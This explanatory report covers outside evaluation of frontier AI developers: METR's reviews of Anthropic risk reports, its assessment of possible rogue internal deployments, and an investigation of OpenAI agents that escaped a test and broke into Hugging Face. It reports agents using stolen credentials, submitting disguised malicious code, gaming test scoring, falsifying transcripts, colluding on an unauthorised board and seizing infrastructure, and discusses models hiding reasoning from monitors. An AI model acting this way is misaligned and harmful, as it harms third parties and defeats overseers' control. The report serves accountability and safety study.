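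| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

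Access that lets someone change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, but every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only ask the model questions might use its answers to train a copy. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends add to the danger at every level. Developers can reduce this added danger cheaply by using accounts that expire automatically.

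Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of their real cases do not involve evaluators. In one that comes close, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had let the files leave its control, which an audit does not require. The matrix also covers only the dangers of granting access, so a developer that used it to decide what to withhold would need to assess separately what evaluators would miss as a result.

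### Checking a result without seeing the secrets

Companies planning a merger already let outside "clean teams" study their secrets in isolated "clean rooms". These teams take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI audits. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and work on monitored computers or at the developer's offices, and different auditors could handle different secrets. Developers can also let evaluators run some white-box tests through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave the company's servers.

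The arrangements also have to hide the auditors' test questions from the company, so that it cannot train its next model on them.

Secure computing could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads the test questions, both in encrypted form. A program that both have inspected then runs the test and releases only the agreed result. The chip adds an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program it ran, so anyone who checks the signature can confirm the score without trusting either party. A company could use this method to prove its model's perplexity on a secret text. Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and would need separate evidence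 that the model in the enclave was the one the company uses.

OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. As of January 2026 they had tested only small models not in commercial use. In other pilots, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. The companies had to trust these evaluators with their secrets, but the evaluators could look for faults that a fixed program in an enclave would miss.

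Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need to trust a chip. A developer would first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one model without revealing the model. It would then publish a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint has a certain property, such as a given test score. Anyone could check the proof, but producing one for a frontier model still takes too much computation to be practical. Neither a proof nor an enclave can show that the company has no other model.

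### The narrower role, and the limits of testing

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives outsiders a smaller role. In an August 2025 report, summarised by Hurel and colleagues, it lists three functions for third parties: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its safety claims with independent methods, and supplying skills or staff that the developer lacks. This work is meant to complement the developer's internal work, not replace it.

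Brundage and colleagues also think audits complement internal work, but they would give auditors much more authority. Auditors would choose their own measures and widen the inquiry when they found something unexpected. They would examine management as well as models, and reach an overall conclusion. The company could correct factual errors and respond to the draft, but not dictate the result. If it refused access without good reason, the auditors would count that against it, as financial auditors do.

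An advantage of the Forum's version is that evaluators can carry it out now, without having to certify a company as safe. The science of evaluation may not be able to support certification, and Brundage and colleagues themselves supply much of the evidence for this objection. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Test questions leak into training data. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on the attackers' skill. Organisations disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and small differences in method can change the results substantially. There are no generally accepted criteria for auditing a frontier developer. A certificate based on such evidence could make the public too confident.

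The proposal would limit what auditors claim. Each report would state its assurance level, what the auditors could not examine and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The certificate would lapse if the company made a material change to the system, though experts have not yet agreed on what counts as material. Before a test, auditors would decide what result would count as a failure, and they would document their work so that others could repeat it. An oversight body would set lasting goals for audits and let the methods change as the science improved.

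Much of an audit also does not depend on that science. Auditors can use records and interviews to establish whether staff followed the release procedure, left out bad results or concealed a model. The answer is convincing for claims of this kind, but weaker for the broader conclusions that Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to reach, such as agreeing with a company that its models pose little risk. A higher assurance level means that auditors have checked more of the company's account, but it does not make a poor test informative. Auditors might prove that a developer had run every test it promised and reported every result without anyone knowing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. Even at level 3, the best available alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses.

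## METR's reviews of company risk reports and its assessment of four developers

METR, the nonprofit that calculated the sevenfold acceleration from OpenAI's loss figures, has also examined evidence that developers don't publish. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and argues that its safeguards suffice. In May 2026 METR published an assessment of four developers.

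METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023 when it became a separate nonprofit, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). By then it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR corrected people who took this work for auditing, describing it as informal pilots and research collaborations. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the version OpenAI released.

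### Who pays METR

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses and relies mainly on donations. The Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, raised about $17 million for it in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. METR also lists the AI Security Institute and several foundations among its funders, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

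METR refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, according to its *Why donate?*. METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. It allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes cited accepting these donations, along with using models that developers provide for free, as examples of METR's conflicting incentives.

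According to ETV Bharat, METR still accepts that free use and relies on it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models and internal records. A developer that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate with future ones, though it could not cut METR's income.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or deliberately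 doing poor safety research. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. They also thought it unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR began its review on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team and sample data from its tests for misbehaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous skill and had not penalised the model for writing out bad intentions in its reasoning.

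METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR approach other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

The list of assumptions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for admitting bad intentions may learn to hide them, and its reasoning would then look harmless even if the model was unsafe.

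METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. To judge those abilities, it drew on Anthropic's estimates of how far training had scaled up between models, which METR could not directly verify.

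An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had revised its report to meet some objections and answered others in conversation. The revisions improved the risk report, but readers could no longer see how well Anthropic had argued its case before METR examined it. For its next two reviews, METR published separate documents on the original report and the revised one.

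### The review of March 2026

Anthropic's report of 11 February 2026 made much the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

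METR mainly doubted Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, because the model may have recognised them as tests. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so they could have missed more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

On 3 March Anthropic sent METR a revised report. METR reviewed both versions but advised readers to use its review of the February version, the one it first received.

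### The staff survey behind the review of May 2026

METR's next review covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and so could not fully automate AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for other fields.

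Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so all 16 could have chosen "unlikely" while believing that the risk was substantial.

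METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies further weaknesses in the survey. Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help rule a higher safety level in or out. The heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

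Five of the 16 employees at first chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so its follow-up would not have caught an employee who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer.

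METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately. In its own randomised trial, experienced programmers had overestimated how much AI tools helped them. This is a reason to distrust the answers to Anthropic's survey, whether they suggest more danger or less. It is not evidence that the survey understated the danger, because such a mistake would make a model look more capable than it was.

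The argument built on the survey also had gaps. Anthropic did not explain why AI would take over AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this order was likely but wanted evidence. Anthropic also treated full automation as the point where danger began. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction, AI could advance far faster without full automation.

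METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Some of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it. When a company uses a model only internally, reviewers have no record of public use to consult.

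METR gave Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In one version METR assessed the risk report as it stood, and in the other it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

| Point | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | Significant issue: one of the 16 never answered the question directly | Removed, as METR expected a correction |
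| Anthropic's description of the improvements to tools and software | Minor issue: it omitted the survey's word "modest" | Removed, as METR expected a correction |
| Design of the survey and gaps in the argument | Several issues, some significant | Unchanged |
| Verdict | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Unchanged |

Anthropic's expected changes would describe the survey more accurately but would not make it better evidence. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track more direct signs of faster progress, such as the efficiency of its training methods. When METR published its reviews on 8 May, neither the reviews nor Anthropic's report applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

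METR had not reviewed the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a subject in which it lacks expertise. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Another reviewer might also have missed the gap, but METR's agreement about automated research provided no evidence about the weapons sections.

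### The reviews of October and November 2026

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that models act against people's intentions where the consequences could be severe. It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but was less confident than before, according to rud.is, because its best tests no longer distinguished between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic invited METR to review the misalignment section, and METR published its review on 20 October. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

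Anthropic had defined a point at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It planned to have stronger security and closer internal monitoring in place by then. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached that point. METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and on 5 November published a review of the section on automated research and a longer report on the acceleration.

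METR saw much more than it had for the earlier reviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys and data on its spending on AI agents. It also provided figures on training efficiency, which METR had in May recommended tracking. METR conducted about 15 interviews with important staff, but the agreed scope excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

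METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's was higher because it included private evidence on unreleased models. METR warned that the index could exaggerate the acceleration because it covers only tasks that are easy to check.

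METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, just short of Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it probably had.

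METR read both the public version of the August report and a private one, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. In May, it had similarly objected that Anthropic was overlooking acceleration short of full automation. METR published its August conclusion while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but investors might welcome news that the company was improving its models twice as fast. The conclusion is therefore a weaker test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism than, for example, a finding that its safeguards had failed.

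Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its progress, including how it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and announce new safety and security measures.

### The Frontier Risk Report on four developers

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied how each company used AI agents internally instead of reviewing a report on one model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as more promising than assessing a model at its public release, because it can be repeated regularly. It also covers models that the public never sees.

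Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR set the agents eight open-ended tasks, ran standard tests and studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. It sorted the evidence by means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and shut it down.

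METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

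A company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, until it had approved any non-public information for the public report. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and left, and the public report would have covered fewer companies. Readers can't infer anything from the absence of other developers, since METR may not have asked them, or they may have declined or withdrawn.

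Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where those details had been removed.

METR also changed what it wrote to preserve its relationships with the companies. It rarely pushed back on redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful examiner would leave out many such claims anyway, but if METR did not hold favourable claims to the same standard, its report would make the companies look better than the evidence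 justified. Without comparisons, an insurer or business customer can't use the report to choose the safer developer.

METR stood by its conclusions and acknowledged these limits, saying it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also argued that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. One reader responded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's refusal of payment does not remove this dependence, because a company can still withhold the access METR needs for its next assessment.

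### What the companies could remove

METR negotiated different publication terms for each exercise.

| Exercise | Companies' rights over the text | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Review before publication, with an informal understanding that it would only protect confidential information | Changed nothing |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Used neither |
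| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of their own non-public information, and silent exit | Removed some supporting details |
| Report on Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In May, Anthropic had the power to stop METR from publishing its review, but it let the criticism appear. METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had blocked it, outsiders could have asked what had happened to it. In the Frontier Risk Report, a company could withdraw silently and avoid that question.

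By November Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions, but readers could check far less of the reasoning than in May, when anyone could see why an answer of "below 50%" was poor evidence of a very low risk. The full November report ran to about 100 pages, and the public version omits most of the evidence for the 80% estimate. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. According to ETV Bharat, METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

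McCandlish justified the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR had described. This is a good reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government body that can protect secrets. thezvi urged Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

By early November 2026, METR had published five reviews of company risk reports, all about Anthropic. They are good evidence that a developer can invite a reviewer and then let it disagree in public, but they don't show how a less willing developer would respond to the same criticism.

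## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

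OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. The investigators had to use records that only OpenAI held to reconstruct what more than a thousand agents had done, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic had judged the company's argument about what its models might do.

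### The terms

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July that covered seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, and how their reasoning developed. They would also look for concealment and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, even though it could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and most of the agents that misbehaved had such tasks.

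OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal servers on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Checking the 26 June claim was outside the investigation's scope, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices and could not search its systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

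The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. They could therefore read what the model had done but not test how it would behave in other circumstances. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Ajeya Cotra called locking the model away a natural reaction to legal and public pressure, but thought researchers inside and outside OpenAI should be able to experiment on it securely.

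As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. The investigators could not have done the analysis without this access. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could use the models, and at their request it raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

### Using AI to read the evidence

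Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had been only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand.

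These AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

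GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's computers might have given them a second reading without sending any records outside the company.

Wijk and colleagues had the AI readers search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. For three of these, including evading security checks, they did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. They thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that without AI they could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time they had.

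### How the picture changed over three visits

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and part of the message archive. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts, but the full archive arrived only late on the last day. In their draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

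On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data that would settle this. OpenAI replied that gathering it would take too long. It chose to go ahead with the existing data, on the understanding that the report would describe the gaps, and invited them back to ask questions about it.

During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the archive and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in their transcripts. Fifteen is a small sample, but OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion,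 and that search had missed most of the agents' work.

OpenAI then collected a larger set of transcripts with a simpler search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the new set. They estimated that the set covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, because many transcripts were missing short stretches.

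| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | What the agents discussed, but not how well they cooperated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | How hundreds of agents divided up and built on one another's work |

The extra data changed the substance of the report. Before the third visit, the investigators knew that agents told one another to hold or stop, but could not tell whether this was real coordination or play-acting. They had also thought that a recurring name in the messages referred to a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent directing much of the work. On the third visit, they discovered that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsified entries they found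 were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

If OpenAI had kept to its two-day plan, the public would have received an accurate report on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. The investigators learned that evidence was missing because they checked whether the data was complete. OpenAI then supplied the rest, though it could have refused.

The investigators still had to trust OpenAI's assurance that it had not edited the transcripts, though they saw no evidence that it had. The tracing test also could not detect agents that had communicated only by other routes. OpenAI copied the message archive on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that held it, so the agents could have altered the archive before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues considered this unlikely.

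### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had a guaranteed right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they could not agree, a statement on the first page would indicate whether OpenAI had removed something important that the text did not describe. According to the published statement, there was no such removal.

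This arrangement prevents a company from secretly removing something the investigators consider important, but readers still lose the information. OpenAI, for example, removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also did not allow the investigators to publish the exact number of agents in the test. Cotra could say only that there were tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 joined the unauthorised message board. The share that joined could therefore be from about 1% to 6%, and anyone estimating how often such agents misbehave would want a more precise figure.

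OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, saying that more would expose its intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. For the public report, they quoted the thirty they thought most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases as such. The reasoning was often cryptic, and in places the investigators were unsure what it meant. Outside experts who might interpret a paraphrased passage differently cannot check the original wording.

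OpenAI commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The first-page statement covers only information that OpenAI removed, not these changes.

### What only OpenAI has described

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on the same day. At 37 pages, it is shorter than the investigators' 91-page report but covers a much longer period. It describes agents communicating without permission during training in May, how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, and what the company plans to change. All of this was outside the investigators' scope.

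Some of OpenAI's disclosures reflect poorly on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the same kind of test that later led to the attack. The staff on call said the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal server. It took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The June alert fell within the period the investigators examined, but their seven questions did not cover how OpenAI handled it, so no outsider has reported on whether the decision to continue was reasonable.

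The most serious omission is what happened after 13 July. According to OpenAI's report, on 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure. Some ran on a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that METR could not examine this episode and that OpenAI wrote little about it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, considered the episode the most concerning part of the affair.

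The investigators could not assess the extent of the security breach, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, or its planned remedies. They also could not ask whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, and that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had written that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and journalists had assumed that they went there to steal them. The finding matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

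Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the investigators' work in its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Only OpenAI and advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, therefore vouch for its reassuring statements, such as its claims that the incident did not affect customer data and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected it. On the safeguards, the investigators said only that filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

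Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Forlini found the report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Patel objected that METR had not evaluated the most alarming part of the incident or the training that led to it. Other critics thought the team was too small and the questions were too narrow. Some argued that a report should not be called independent if the company under investigation can remove text from it and decide whom to invite next time. One thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not study how the agents' cooperation began.

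Withdrawing publicly would have drawn attention to the restrictions but left the public with only OpenAI's account. The investigators instead published the restrictions with their findings, so readers can judge how much weight to give the findings. The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's use of the report. Announcing an independent review makes a company's whole response more credible, but this review covered only the agents' behaviour over about a week.

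METR said that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". No law required OpenAI to allow an outside investigation, but it allowed one while its own inquiry was still under way, and it supplied more data when the investigators showed that what they had was incomplete. Other developers would do well to copy that. But if they also copied how OpenAI set the scope, they could invite outsiders to study how their models misbehaved while preventing them from examining how managers responded.

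Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future serious incidents, and that this worry affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They did not say which decisions they would otherwise have made differently, so readers cannot correct for the effect. METR had made a similar admission about its assessment of four developers in May.

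This worry applies mostly to matters of judgement, such as how severe the behaviour was, how much to emphasise a gap in the data and whether to press a point against the company. The investigators may have softened the report somewhat on these points. They had little room to soften figures such as the number of agents involved or the share of messages traced.

### METR's proposals for future investigations

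METR set out its recommendations for such investigations in July, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It said companies should keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also said independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the four developers it assessed in May.

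Records matter most for incidents that harm nobody outside the company. The public learned of this incident after Hugging Face noticed an intruder. Patel asked whether anyone would have heard about it if the agents had compromised only OpenAI. Cotra replied that the industry has no standard or mandatory process for tracking and reporting incidents.

METR wants investigators to answer two sets of questions. The first is about the misbehaviour, including how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about its causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would reliably address it. The August investigation covered much of the first set and none of the second. The investigators also had less access than METR had recommended.

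| METR's recommendation | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could not run the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| For deeper inquiries, retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the scope |

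METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could come first to give the public the basic facts sooner. The August investigation did this for the attack on Hugging Face, but when it was published, no outsider had done the same for the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

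## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: the terms fought over in autumn 2026

METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI for about two days at a time, and the company decided whether to invite them back. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer's offices and systems for an extended period. By mid-November the two companies had announced very different terms.

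### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He also wanted the companies to bring in outside evaluators with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and a few days later OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

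The contrast between METR's May and November reports on Anthropic shows that a company can grant access without giving up editorial control, or give up that control without granting access.

Late in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how it should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation.

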